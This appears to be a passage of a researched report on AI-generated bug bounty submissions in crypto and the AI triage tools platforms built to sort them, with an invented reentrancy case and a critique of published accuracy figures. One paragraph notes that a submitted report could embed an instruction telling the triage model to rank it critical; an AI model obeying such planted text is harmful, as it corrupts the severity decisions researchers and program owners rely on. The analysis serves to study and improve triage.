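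### Stricter rules and reputation scores

The earliest responses mostly made it riskier to send a bad report. Cosmos changed its rules because of AI and now requires a valid proof of concept. Researchers who repeatedly send it low-quality reports can lose their rewards or their place in the program. Bugcrowd began reviewing accounts after ten invalid reports in a row, and could suspend researchers for 30 days if they had passed on AI output without checking it. In May, the software hosting company GitHub announced stricter standards for its HackerOne program. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub criticized reports of attacks that work only in theory and reports with no proof of concept, and warned that ineligible reports may lower a researcher's HackerOne scores.

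These penalties apply only after someone has read the bad reports. A sender can also open a new account, which is one reason platforms later added identity checks.

A minimum reputation score prevents researchers who fall below it from submitting reports. Node.js, a widely used open-source system for running JavaScript, adopted one early in the year after its volunteers received over 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, more than they could handle. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) set the minimum at 1.0 on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a researcher's past reports. At first, newcomers with no score could still submit a limited number of reports. On February 19, Node.js ended this exception and told newcomers to contact its security team through a chat channel.

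HackenProof lets programs set a minimum number of reputation points. 1inch requires 100 points for both its Aqua and Smart Contract programs, according to HackenProof's *1inch Aqua* and *1inch Smart Contract*. Researchers earn points for valid reports to other programs, but also for completing their profile and taking part in the platform's activities. The score therefore reflects both skill and persistence, and a patient person with an automated tool could probably earn part of it.

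It's unclear whether the threshold helped. At most 185 of Aqua's 657 reports arrived between July and late November, fewer than 40 a month, compared with 79 a month in the first half of the year. But reports may have fallen anyway as interest in a new program faded, platforms added other restrictions during those months, and 1inch may already have required the points before July.

The main argument against thresholds is that a newcomer can find an important flaw. Only eight of Aqua's 217 researchers earned anything in the first half of the year, so 1inch could have turned away most of the others without losing a rewarded report. But it would have had to know which eight to keep, and nobody has published how many points they had when they submitted. Thresholds also add to the advantage that researchers with higher reputations already had, according to Zheng and colleagues. For a program that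 guards a large sum of money, a minimum score looks safe only if newcomers have another way to submit reports and someone reads them.

### Programs that closed

Code4rena, which ran audit contests and hosted bounty programs, announced in May that it would shut down. The Ritz Herald lists the closure among the effects of the flood of AI-generated reports but cites no source. Immunefi took on Code4rena's bounty customers, and its statement, quoted in AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’* (2026), refers only to a decision to wind down operations. TodayOnChain's *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision* mentions hacks and falling deposits across decentralized finance as background. Neither article mentions such reports.

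The security company Zellic bought Code4rena in 2024 and later stopped charging platform fees for its contests. In *Code4rena will run audit contests for free*, Luna Tong of Zellic explains that contest platforms are simple, nearly interchangeable software that makes more sense as a public good than as a business. A service that brings in no fees is easy to close, so a commercial decision seems a more likely reason for the closure than a flood of reports, but this is an inference from Zellic's pricing.

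Other closures did involve AI. Zcash Community Grants, which funds work on the cryptocurrency Zcash, ended its bounty program because of a growing number of duplicate and speculative reports. ZCG (2026) says that the program had uncovered important flaws, but that checking the other reports took engineers away from fixing those flaws. The program also had organisational trouble. A researcher with several accepted reports wrote under the announcement that nobody could say who decided on payment. The researcher also quoted a Zcash developer as saying that the program's designers had never discussed its severity rules with the code's maintainers.

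Nym, which runs a privacy network, stopped paying fixed rewards and now pays at its own discretion for severe findings. Nym's *From AI slop to formal verification* says the program mostly attracted AI slop, but also gives an upcoming audit as a reason for the change. Google cited invalid automated reports when it paused its open-source program in October, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026).

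ZCG partly based its decision on curl's experience. A few months after curl stopped paying for reports, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that nearly all security reports now used AI and that most were very good. This suggests that the money attracted the bad reports and AI only made them easier to produce. The same may not be true in crypto, however, because someone who finds a way to drain a smart contract can take the money instead of reporting the flaw. A reply to ZCG's announcement made this objection and suggested moving the program to a platform with proper triage.

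A spokesperson for THORChain, a service for trading between blockchains, said it had retired its bounty program because of a high volume of AI-generated submissions, according to The Defiant's *V12 Says THORChain Silently Patched Its Critical Bug*. The spokesperson gave this explanation during a dispute over an unpaid report, and THORChain had already argued publicly in 2024 over about $270,000 that Immunefi had ruled it owed a researcher. Still, researchers date the closure to March, which fits the timing of the surge.

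The unpaid report came from V12, a startup with an automated code-auditing tool. V12 says it told THORChain on April 28 about a flaw that could release funds before a deposit was confirmed. On May 15, an attacker stole about $10.7 million from THORChain. The Defiant noted that V12's description closely matched the flaw that outside investigators blamed for the theft, but the spokesperson said the two were unrelated. THORChain told V12 it no longer had a bounty program, and V12 announced that it would publish working attack code for other flaws that THORChain had not yet fixed.

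## May to September 2026: how the new AI triage tools sort a crypto bug report

Platforms gave AI more of the early work of sorting reports for the programs that stayed open. HackenProof has published the most about how its tools do this. By September 2026, any customer could connect an AI assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude, to HackenProof's database of reports. Customers who paid HackenProof to sort their reports could also choose how much of the work to leave to hBrain, the company's own AI system.

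### Connecting an assistant to the reports

HackenProof's connection lets an AI assistant fetch data from the platform and send back changes. Without it, a triager who wants help from a chatbot has to paste in the report, the program's rules and any earlier reports that look similar. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an assistant call functions in other software. To set it up, a user copies a key from their HackenProof account into the assistant's settings, according to HackenProof's *MCP Server*.

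HackenProof's *Available Tools* lists 23 functions, 14 of which only read data. They let the model look up a program's scope, rewards and rules, search its reports and the comments people left on earlier ones, and open attachments. Horlan, in *AI-Powered Bug Bounty Triage*, adds that the model can consult HackenProof's severity guides. The other nine functions let the model set a report's status and severity, add labels, and post comments, which it can edit or delete for only 15 minutes.

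None of the 23 functions pays a bounty or runs a proof of concept, so an assistant needs other software to test an attack.

The function that opens a report returns a shortened version unless the assistant requests the full text. This saves time on reports with very long proofs, but a model that reads only the shortened version could miss the line that the whole claim depends on. Reports also come from strangers, and a report could include an instruction to rank it as critical. A model that followed the instruction could change the report's severity, which is worse than writing a bad summary.

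### Written instructions and bulk mode

The connection alone doesn't give the model HackenProof's policies, so the company also publishes two sets of instructions, called skills. Horlan says HackenProof uses its triage skills internally. They cover the order of the checks and some awkward cases, such as tokens that deduct a fee from every transfer, so that a contract receives less than the amount sent. A listing on ethereum.org, *HackenProof Triage Skill*, describes the instructions as suitable for both Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

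These instructions are public, so careful researchers can use them to check a report before sending it. But people can also have a model write a report that passes every formal check without describing a real flaw, so the formal checks will probably become less useful.

With one skill, the user asks for a report by its number, and the model checks it, sets its status and severity, and posts a comment. The other skill goes through all the open reports in several programs and proposes which ones to close. HackenProof's *Claude Code Skills (Plugins)* suggests this second skill for people who monitor 10 to 20 programs, and says it changes nothing until the user approves.

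The user can link each program to a local copy of its code and to a blockchain explorer, a website that shows the contracts on a blockchain. Both links are optional, so the model may propose closing a report without access to the code. The approval step protects researchers only if the user checks the proposals, and a user with 50 proposed closures may be tempted to accept them all without checking them.

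Splunk, a software company, has a similar tool that is meant to make the engineer's approval a real check. An engineer there told the model to gather evidence, propose a verdict and stop if the proof was missing. The model posts its verdict to the ticket, and the engineer reviews the evidence before approving or revising it. Sorting one report by hand used to take two or three hours, several times Elastic's estimate, so the tool could save a lot of work even with a careful review.

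### hBrain and the three service levels

HackenProof sells triage at three levels, and customers can switch between them:

- At the manual level, analysts review and reproduce every report. HackenProof suggests this for programs with complex scopes.
- At the AI level, hBrain flags duplicates, filters out spam and out-of-scope reports, estimates severity, and organises reports for review. This is meant for programs that receive many reports.
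- At the hybrid level, hBrain does the same early work, but analysts confirm every decision and handle the conversation with the researcher.

In September, HackenProof recommended hybrid triage for most programs and promised that no decision would go out without review, but it made no such promise for the AI level. At that level, it is unclear who reviews the reports that hBrain organises, or whether anyone looks at those it filters out as spam. By October, according to Ng, HackenProof said it was handling 70% of submissions with no human involvement.

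Hybrid triage is appealing because of the volume of reports. HackenProof averaged 6,100 a month in the third quarter, or about 200 a day. At half an hour each, they would take about 100 hours of skilled work a day, or roughly 13 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If hBrain's preparation cut the time to five minutes per report, two or three analysts could manage. Analysts working by hand would also struggle to meet HackenProof's two-hour target, which its triage service applies at weekends too, whenever many reports arrived at once.

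But five minutes is not enough to reproduce a complicated attack. An analyst who confirms a verdict that quickly is mostly checking whether the AI's explanation makes sense. That may be fine if the report describes a function that doesn't exist, but it is much riskier if the flaw is subtle and the AI has misread it.

### An invented report, step by step

Suppose a protocol called Harbor keeps its users' ether in a smart contract. When a user withdraws, the contract sends the ether and then sets the user's balance to zero. To guard against reentrancy, Harbor's developers added a lock that blocks new withdrawals until the current one has finished. The contract also lets users transfer their balances to one another, but the transfer function doesn't check the lock.

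A researcher reports the following attack. The attacker deposits 10 ether and withdraws it. As soon as the ether arrives, the attacker's contract calls the transfer function and moves the 10-ether balance, which Harbor hasn't yet set to zero, to a second account. The withdrawal then finishes and sets the first account's balance to zero. The second account still has a balance of 10 ether, which the attacker withdraws. The attacker has put in 10 ether and taken out 20, and can repeat this until the contract is nearly empty.

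**Version and scope.** The model compares the contract's address and version with the list published in the program's rules. An exact match is enough to settle whether the contract is in scope. If the flaw is in a shared library that Harbor's contract uses but the scope doesn't mention, someone has to use judgment.

In bulk mode, the model reads whichever version of the code is open on the user's computer, unless the settings name another. If Harbor's developers had already added the missing lock to their next release, the model could read that safe code and conclude that the researcher was wrong, while the live contract remained open to theft. A link to the blockchain explorer would reduce this risk, because the model could check the contract that holds the money.

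To check for duplicates, the model searches earlier reports for terms such as "withdraw" and "reentrancy" and reads the closest matches. It finds one called "Reentrancy in withdraw", which an analyst closed because the lock stops a second withdrawal. The new report sounds almost the same, but its attack gets around the lock by using the transfer function. Simple rules can find the old report, but telling the two attacks apart requires understanding both.

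**Proof of concept.** The model can see from the program's settings whether researchers must provide a proof of concept. For example, HackenProof's *Hyperbridge Protocol*, the page for a service that connects blockchains, marks it as required. The model can easily check that the researcher attached one, but deciding whether it proves the claim is harder. In Harbor's case, the test should attack the real contract instead of a simplified imitation, give the attacker no special rights, and end with the attacker holding more ether than at the start.

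The best way to check a report is to run the attack it describes. At the manual and hybrid levels, HackenProof's analysts would do this. A customer with a suitable assistant could have it run the attack on a private copy of the blockchain, preferably on an isolated computer, since the code comes from a stranger.

**Comparison with the source code.** HackenProof's *Codebase Security Review with MCP* gives the example of a claimed reentrancy flaw in a withdrawal function. Claude finds the contract, follows the sequence of calls, and checks whether the protection is missing. If it checked only the withdrawal function for the Harbor report, it would find the lock on withdrawals, classify the contract as safe, and propose closing a report of a critical flaw. It also has to check which other functions the attacker can call before the withdrawal ends.

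OpenAI's *Triage a backlog* describes a similar check for Codex. The model treats each finding as an unproven claim and traces how an attacker's data could reach a dangerous operation, including any security controls along the way. It reads the code without running it.

A model that reads the code can quickly detect when a report cites a function that doesn't exist. It is less reliable at showing that an attack can't work, because it has to rule out every route the attacker might take. A working proof of concept is therefore a much better reason to accept the Harbor report than a model's confident reading of the code is to reject it.

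**Severity.** HackenProof's *Smart contracts* ranks direct theft of funds as critical, so the Harbor report is easy to rank. Other reports fit more than one rank. For instance, manipulating a price feed is high severity, but serious mispricing that leaves a protocol unable to cover its debts is critical. An attacker could cause that mispricing by manipulating a price feed, so someone has to decide which description fits better.

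Like Immunefi, HackenProof may downgrade or reject a report of an attack that needs special privileges. If transfers were switched off and only Harbor's owner could turn them on, the right severity would depend partly on whether the owner planned to do so, which the code can't show. Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, told Help Net Security that AI is less reliable at finding flaws that depend on how a business operates. AI triage probably has the same weakness.

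The Harbor report should get the status "Triaged", which HackenProof uses for valid reports that it passes to the customer. According to its *Reports Basics*, HackenProof can also close a report as "Informative" if it was useful but needs no immediate action, "Not Applicable" if it was invalid or unrelated to security, or "Spam" if it had no useful information. If HackenProof asks for more details and gets no reply for over 15 days, it closes the report as "Not Applicable" without deducting reputation points.

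These labels affect researchers even when no bounty is due. For example, in programs that charge a submission fee, a researcher who submits a duplicate of a valid report could lose the refund if the duplicate gets the wrong label.

HackenProof's *Triage Workflow* ends with a single action that sets the status, severity and labels and posts a comment. Combining these steps is convenient, but a reviewer who agrees that a report is valid may also approve the wrong severity.

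The comment is most useful when it gives a specific reason. If the model had wrongly rejected the Harbor report, citing the lock on withdrawals, the researcher could answer that the attack goes through the transfer function. A template reply that the report "does not demonstrate a security impact" would give the researcher much less to argue with. HackenProof also promises to alert the customer as soon as it suspects a critical flaw, which should bring in a person quickly, but only if the AI flags the flaw as possibly critical.

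### When are two reports duplicates?

In May, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication" on the project's security mailing list, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). A tool that reliably matched duplicates would save a lot of time, but matching is difficult because similar reports can describe different flaws and people can describe the same flaw in different ways.

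Suppose two more people write to Harbor a week later. The first reports that users' balances add up to more ether than the contract holds. She doesn't mention theft or reentrancy, but the extra balances come from the unlocked transfer function, so her report is a duplicate. The second reports that an attacker can drain the contract by exploiting the way it rounds small deposits. His report might have the same title as the original, "Attacker can drain all ether", but it describes a different flaw, because adding the missing lock would not fix the rounding error.

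A good test is whether one narrow fix stops both attacks. Harbor's developers could add the lock to the transfer function on a private copy and rerun both proofs of concept. If both attacks worked before the change and fail after it, the reports probably share a root cause. The fix has to be narrow because a broad one, such as disabling withdrawals, would stop all three attacks without showing that they were related.

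Apache Magpie, an open-source project that includes tools for sorting security reports, applies a version of this test to flaws with a public fix. It asks the person who reported the flaw to confirm that the fix works, and sorts the report again if it doesn't. Its model can label a report a "probable" duplicate, but the label takes effect only after the project's team agrees.

The test leaves some cases open. If three of Harbor's functions lacked the lock, the developers could edit each function or redesign the code the functions share, so one person could reasonably count three flaws and another could count one. HackenProof's *General Guidelines*, which apply only to its DualDefense audits, tell researchers not to send several reports with the same root cause and give missing access control as an example. Someone applying that rule still has to decide how broadly to define the cause.

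#### Finding the earlier report

A model has to find the right earlier report before it can compare a new one with it. This gets harder as a program grows. Hyperbridge's program has received 2,639 reports, too many to reread carefully each time a new one arrives.

HackenProof's connection lets the model filter reports and search their text, but its listed functions don't include a search by meaning, so the model has to choose good search terms. Searching for "reentrancy" would miss the Harbor report about balances, but searching for the name of the transfer function would probably find it, because people who describe the same flaw often mention the same code.

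Another common method converts each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the closest matches. This can match reports that use different words. But reports with the same symptoms also get similar embeddings, so the rounding flaw would probably look like a strong match too. A model or a person then has to read the candidates and compare their causes.

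Large programs need this closer reading. If a search wrongly matched only 1% of unrelated reports, each new report to Hyperbridge would produce about 26 false matches. A system that closed a report whenever it found any match would reject almost every report.

A report can duplicate a finding that isn't in the platform's database. HackenProof counts a flaw as a duplicate if the customer can show that someone already found it on another platform. HackerOne also counts flaws the customer's team already knew about. 1inch has programs on both HackenProof and Immunefi, so an assistant that can search only HackenProof's reports would miss earlier findings on Immunefi.

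#### Mistakes and old verdicts

Wrongly marking a report as a duplicate can be far worse than missing a duplicate, which wastes an analyst's time. If the model matched the rounding flaw to the original Harbor report, the developers might add the lock, consider both reports resolved, and leave the rounding flaw open to attack. A cautious system would therefore flag possible duplicates freely but require much stronger evidence before closing a report.

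Horlan argues that a model with access to a program's history can apply the judgment of experienced reviewers consistently, even after they leave. It can also repeat their mistakes. Suppose an analyst wrongly rejected the first Harbor report, and ten more people reported the same flaw. Ten analysts reviewing those reports independently would have a good chance of noticing the error, but a model that treated the first rejection as final might close all ten. The model should check old rejections against the code before relying on them, especially when several researchers report the same flaw.

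### Immunefi and HackerOne

Immunefi's managed triage seems closest to HackenProof's hybrid level. Immunefi says AI agents and human triagers filter, validate and prioritise reports. The customer receives a brief on each useful report and makes the final decision. Immunefi includes the service in its enterprise subscription. It doesn't explain which checks the AI handles or whether a person looks at everything the AI filters out.

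HackerOne divides the work among several agents under the name Hai. According to SecurityInformed (2025), in October 2025 one agent looked for urgent reports, another looked for duplicates, a third helped make reports complete, and a fourth, the Insight Agent, searched a program's history. This division should make each agent easier to test. But if the duplicate agent wrongly filters out a report, the others may be unable to correct the mistake.

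The Insight Agent starts when a user clicks a button on a report. Pearson and Russchen write in *Hai Insight Agent* that it produces a summary, a diagram of the attack, and an assessment with a confidence score. It also lists similar reports and explains why each one matches, which is probably its most useful feature for spotting duplicates. A reviewer can see whether the matched reports describe the same mistake in the code or just both mention theft.

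The agent also recommends a severity and a bounty, based partly on the program's past decisions. This could make decisions more consistent, but it could also preserve the advantage that Zheng and colleagues found for researchers with higher reputations. Even if the agent isn't given a researcher's reputation, it could copy past verdicts that reputation influenced.

Pearson and Russchen quote a customer who says the agent cut validation from 20 minutes to five, a 75% reduction. Anthropic's *HackerOne's Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* reports the same reduction, so its headline figure may well come from this one customer. In the quote, the customer doesn't say whether the faster decisions were equally accurate.

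In the launch announcement for its managed service, HackerOne says that AI identifies duplicates and out-of-scope reports and that analysts review the rest. HackerOne's *Hai Triage* promises human oversight, but that could mean checking every filtered report or only an occasional sample. A real flaw that the AI mistakes for a duplicate might therefore never reach an analyst.

### What the companies don't disclose

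None of the three companies explains how its system decides that two reports share a root cause, or what level of confidence it requires before recommending that one be closed. HackerOne says that Hai uses models from suppliers including Anthropic and Amazon. HackenProof publishes instructions for customers' assistants, but doesn't say which model hBrain uses or whether hBrain follows the same instructions. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* gives much more detail about the system the company built to sort HackerOne reports, and compares the system's decisions with human ones.

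The platforms also don't publish how often their reviewers overturn the AI's verdicts or how long they spend on each one. These figures would help customers judge hybrid triage. If reviewers changed 5% of verdicts, they would be catching some mistakes. A rate near zero would be harder to interpret, since the AI might be very accurate or the reviewers might be approving its verdicts without checking them. To tell the difference, a platform could have analysts judge a random sample of reports without seeing the AI's verdicts, then compare the two.

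## Summer 2026: how accurately AI sorts reports when tested

The detailed public tests of AI triage were done on general software. HackenProof sells triage by hBrain but has not published an accuracy test for it. Elastic, HackerOne and Splunk have described tests or trial runs, mostly involving web applications, servers and open-source libraries. Triage for a crypto program involves much of the same work, but the percentages from these tests may not apply to smart contracts.

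*SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test on smart contracts. Its system takes a written audit finding, has a language model write an attack, runs it, repairs the code if it fails, and checks automatically whether the attack worked. It confirmed 64 bugs from 545 findings at an average cost of $0.03. It is unclear from the count how many of the other 481 findings were false alarms and how many were real flaws that the system couldn't exploit.

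In the repeat of the EVMbench test, the best agent recognised most of the flaws behind 22 real thefts, but no agent managed a profitable attack. A triage system that took a failed attack as proof of a bad report would therefore have rejected valid reports of the flaws behind all 22 thefts. Triage is somewhat easier than devising an attack, because a good report includes a proof of concept that the system only has to run.

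### Why agreement is a weak measure

Companies like to report how often an AI system agrees with human triagers, but this rate can be misleading when few reports are valid. If only 50 of 1,000 reports are valid, a system that rejects every report agrees with a perfect human judge 95% of the time and misses all 50 real flaws. A 5% valid rate is realistic, since the share of confirmed reports at curl fell below that in 2025, according to Sims.

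Agreement also depends heavily on what share of the reports are valid. Zheng and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify 1,989 public HackerOne reports as valid or invalid from the text alone. It agreed with the reviewers 82% of the time, but 86% of the reports were valid, so accepting every report would have scored higher. GPT-5 accepted 91% of the valid reports and rejected only 28% of the invalid ones.

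If GPT-5 had the same rates in the program with 1,000 reports, it would accept about 46 of the 50 real flaws and roughly 690 bad reports. Its agreement would fall to 31%, compared with 95% for the system that rejects everything, even though GPT-5 would be much safer.

Real programs differ this much. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) relays figures from a talk about Microsoft's program, which receives around 10,000 reports a month. The share of reports with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%. We could therefore infer very little about a program like curl's from an agreement rate measured at Microsoft.

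Three other measures are more useful:

- The false rejection rate is the share of valid reports that the system rejects.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of invalid reports that the system accepts.
- Precision is the share of accepted reports that are valid.

False rejections do much more harm than false acceptances. Ellis, who helped build Bugcrowd's triage queues, says a false acceptance wastes an hour of work. After a false rejection, the program misses the bug and probably loses the researcher too, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it. I would add that a crypto program also leaves deposits at risk, so the most important number is the false rejection rate for critical flaws.

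Measuring that rate requires many reports of critical flaws. If a system wrongly rejects none of 30, its true rate could still be close to 10%. Wrongly rejecting none of 300 would lower that limit to about 1%. Few programs have anywhere near 300, but Immunefi counts 1,143 confirmed critical reports and could run such a test on smart contracts. It would have to keep the test reports separate from any it used to improve its system.

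### How Elastic's system works

In August, Elastic published the fullest account of a working system. Claude takes each report through eight stages on a small temporary machine that runs none of the researcher's code. It summarises the claim, decides whether the behaviour is a security problem, and assesses whether a realistic attacker could exploit it. It then checks the product and version, scores the severity, judges whether the problem can be reproduced automatically, and recommends what to do. Finally, it checks its own analysis for bias.

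Elastic considers the third stage the most important. Claude has to identify the likely attacker, what access that person already has, and whether the attack would give them anything new. If only an administrator can carry out an attack, and administrators can already read all the data it exposes, the attack adds little or no risk. Elastic's own rules help with the second stage. For instance, some of its features send web requests by design, so such a request is a flaw only if it bypasses a security control or if someone without the right permissions can send it.

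The system then runs a separate review to challenge the conclusion. The reviewing model scores the original report before it receives the first analysis, then checks whether that analysis applied Elastic's rules correctly or copied the researcher's account of the severity. If the review reaches a different conclusion, the system stops and sends both assessments to an engineer.

If the analysis recommends reproducing the flaw, a second machine sets up Elastic's software and carries out the researcher's steps in isolation. Both machines shut down after 30 minutes. Reproduction confirms the flaw about half the time. In the other cases, the researcher often tested an old version, or the software was working as intended.

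Analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15 per report. Reproduction adds $0.80 to $4.90 but is needed for only about 30% of reports, so a typical report costs roughly $2. Elastic compares this with 30 to 60 minutes of a senior engineer's time. But an engineer still makes the final decision, and at $100 an hour even a five-minute review would cost about $8, so the saving depends mostly on how much the system shortens the review.

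### What the 85% covers

Elastic compared the system's recommendations with human decisions on 764 past reports and found 85% agreement. If 60–80% of those reports were invalid, as HackerOne estimates for bug bounties generally, a system that rejected every report would have agreed with the human decisions 60–80% of the time. Elastic's system would then have done only 5 to 25 percentage points better.

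Elastic probably also used the 764 reports to shape the rules. It tuned its system on its entire HackerOne history of 3,317 reports and doesn't say it held back the 764. Rules that fix mistakes on one set of reports usually do better on that set than on new ones. Elastic saw this when rules based on a sample of 300 reports looked effective until it tried them on the full history. It calls performance on new reports "the number that matters" and plans to publish it. By August, the system had been handling live reports for only a few weeks.

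Elastic gives no false rejection rate, but its figures for a sample of 300 reports suggest that the system rejected roughly 24% of valid ones. Over five rounds of tuning, accuracy rose from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. At 84% accuracy, the system made 48 mistakes. If it accepted 90 reports, in line with the roughly 30% that get past analysis, then at 68% precision 61 of those were valid and 29 were not. The remaining 19 mistakes were valid reports that it rejected, out of 80 valid reports in total.

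If the system instead accepted 120 reports, the same calculation gives about 11%. The published figures are therefore compatible with very different levels of risk, and they don't separate critical flaws from minor ones.

Elastic says the system rejected too many real reports of cross-site scripting and accepted too many false reports of injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a program's input. Access control, the rules on who may do what, was the hardest category.

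Elastic also gives the system its analysts' past acceptance rate for each category of report, and has it require stronger evidence where that rate is low. This improved accuracy more than any other change. It makes sense on average, but it also means that a report of a critical flaw needs stronger evidence if it falls in a category with many bad reports.

HackerOne's AI filters Elastic's reports first, and Elastic's system receives only those sent on for validation. Elastic's system therefore cannot correct the first filter's mistake if it rejects a real flaw. If each system wrongly rejected 5% of real flaws and their mistakes were independent, together they would reject almost 10%. A customer needs the false rejection rate for the whole process, but neither company publishes it.

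Elastic says that the 15% of reports on which the system and a person disagree go straight to people. But the system can't pick out those reports in advance, because there is no disagreement to detect until a person has decided. The separate review caught problems in roughly 15% of cases during testing, but Elastic doesn't show that these were the same reports.

It also argues that accuracy affects efficiency but not safety, because people make every final decision. That holds only if the engineers check the verdicts before approving them.

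Some of the disagreements may be human mistakes, though. OpenZeppelin found invalid flaws in EVMbench's answer key, and benchmarks can also mislabel real flaws as false alarms. *SastBench* (2026) tests how well models sort alerts from code scanners. In a small test on its data, shmulc found a real database flaw that the benchmark had labelled a false alarm (*Two Open Models vs the Security Benchmark That Humbles the Frontier*). Every model in the test had classified it correctly. To separate human errors from AI errors, a company would need someone to re-examine the disagreements without knowing who gave which verdict.

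### HackerOne's tests of newer models

HackerOne tested a narrower task, confirming from the source code that a reported flaw is real and exploitable. In *We Benchmarked Opus 4.7 on Vulnerability Validation. Here's What We Found*, published by late April, Mazlumoglu, Van Der Velde and Wijpkema compared Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 in two tests, giving both models the same tools.

The first test used findings from open-source projects that human analysts had already marked valid or invalid. Opus 4.7 was about 2.5 percentage points more accurate overall than the other model and about 2 points better at detecting invalid findings, while the two were equally good at recognising valid ones. HackerOne doesn't give the number of findings or either model's actual accuracy, so the improvement could be from 60% to 62.5% or from 95% to 97.5%. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because overall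 accuracy can't rise by 2.5 points if it rose by 2 on one group and not at all on the other. Rounding or cases without a clear verdict might explain this.

The second test used publicly known flaws from an academic collection of nearly 7,000 records. For each flaw, HackerOne prepared a copy of the code from before the fix and another from after it. The agent received one copy and a description of the flaw, and had to decide whether that copy was vulnerable. Opus 4.7's precision was about 14 points higher than Opus 4.6's, and its overall accuracy was about 3.5 points higher. Opus 4.6 raised roughly 3.5 times as many false alarms. When it called a critical flaw real, it was right six times out of ten, while Opus 4.7 was almost always right.

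HackerOne says that Opus 4.6 caught nearly every real flaw and may still suit customers who can't risk missing one, even though these results appear to clearly favor Opus 4.7. HackerOne doesn't say how many more real flaws Opus 4.7 missed.

As an invented example, suppose the test had 100 vulnerable copies and 100 fixed ones, and Opus 4.6 recognised 95 of the vulnerable copies but raised false alarms on 30 of the fixed ones. With 3.5 times fewer false alarms, Opus 4.7 would raise about nine, getting 21 more fixed copies right. But a 3.5-point rise in accuracy means only seven more correct answers out of 200, so Opus 4.7 would have to miss 14 more vulnerable copies, recognising 81 instead of 95. Its precision would rise from 76% to 90%, which matches the published improvement.

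In this example, the false rejection rate rises from 5% to 19%. Other starting numbers also fit, and some give a worse result for Opus 4.7. Cases without a verdict could also change the result. But the published gains probably came with considerably more missed flaws, and a crypto program might reasonably prefer the older model.

Models with similar precision can miss very different shares of security reports. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction* (2026) compared a Gemini model with a GPT model at picking out security problems from ordinary bug reports. Precision, the share of flagged reports that were actually about security, was 22% for Gemini and 26% for GPT. But Gemini found 74% of the security reports, while GPT found only 23% and so missed about three times as many.

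A later HackerOne test found much higher accuracy. In *GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Sonnet 4.6*, Prins, Wijpkema and Mazlumoglu tested three models on 38 cases, and the best model got one more verdict right than the worst. All three were at least 80% accurate with a generic agent. After HackerOne improved the instructions and tools, accuracy rose to 98% with each model.

Part of that improvement came from having the agent compare the code before and after a fix. This helps check whether a fix works, but a newly reported flaw has no fix to compare. HackerOne also seems to have measured the improvement on the same cases that exposed the original mistakes. One error in 38 is still compatible with a true error rate above 10%.

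The same models also judged reports about a real web application, some of them exaggerated or fabricated. Given identical inputs, GPT-5.5 labeled a report of a confirmed flaw "Fabricated" on its first run and "Valid" on its second. Both Claude models gave consistent verdicts. A platform could easily check for inconsistency by running each rejected report through the model again, but a model can also be consistently wrong.

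Better models may not improve triage as much as they improve bug hunting. XBOW found Claude Mythos extremely powerful at auditing source code but less powerful at validating exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

### Splunk's case-by-case approach

Splunk improved its tool by reviewing hundreds of test runs over two months. The tool sorted new reports in some runs and checked whether a fix worked in others. When a verdict was wrong, the engineer in charge, Gabriel Nitu, added the lesson to the tool's product knowledge, rules or evidence checks. By the end, the earlier error patterns no longer appeared in the runs he reviewed.

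Nitu declines to give an accuracy figure, arguing that "99% confidence" means nothing without a defined set of cases, known answers and measured errors. He is right, but as with Elastic's tuning, when known error patterns disappear, it shows only that the tool learned from those cases. It could still make new kinds of mistakes. The measures he tracks over time are more promising because they include changed verdicts, reopened cases and reports that the tool matched to the wrong duplicate.

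Splunk's main protection against false rejections is requiring the tool to prove that a rejection is correct. To call a report a duplicate, the tool has to show that it shares a root cause with another report and affects the same operation. To call the reported behaviour intended, it has to find support in the documentation, code, settings or running software. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the report stays open for a person to review. Two AI reviewers also work separately, and the tool compares their findings only after both have finished.

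Under this rule, for example, a tool could reject the invented Harbor report only by showing that the lock on withdrawals stopped the particular attack in the report. More reports would therefore wait for a person, which may be hard to accept for a platform trying to reduce its queue.

### Severity is harder to judge

A system can accept a valid report but rank it so low that nobody looks at it soon. In October, Feng, Li and Zhang (*Narratives Mislead*, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for open-source software. The models scored each report on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the resulting severity with the severity agreed between the software's owner and the reporter.

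With the best instructions, the models chose the right severity for 49.6% of reports. Always answering "medium" would have scored 39.2%. Additional training raised one small model to 56.3%, but the researchers had chosen its settings using the test reports, so that figure is probably too high.

Most mistakes were overestimates. Every combination of model and instructions scored at least 45% of reports too high. When given an example to follow, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Feng and colleagues suggest a good reason for the overestimates. One plausible attack is enough to justify a high score, but a low score requires evidence that nothing worse can happen, and reports rarely provide it.

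Overestimating a report's severity wastes urgent attention, while underestimating it can hide a critical flaw. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rated only two reports critical when 43 were, so it must have rated at least 41 critical reports too low.

These models were old by October 2026, and current ones would probably do better. But Feng and colleagues also gave a much stronger model a report about changing an account's email address without a password. The model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the person who reported the flaw had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers rewrote the report to separate the claims from the observed effect, the same model scored the flaw 4.2.

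Elastic had a similar problem. In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of its system adopted the report's wording without checking it. Crypto platforms avoid some of the complications of CVSS because they rank smart contract flaws by their consequences, but their systems still have to distinguish harm a researcher has demonstrated from harm that merely sounds possible.

### Do the finder and the sorter share blind spots?

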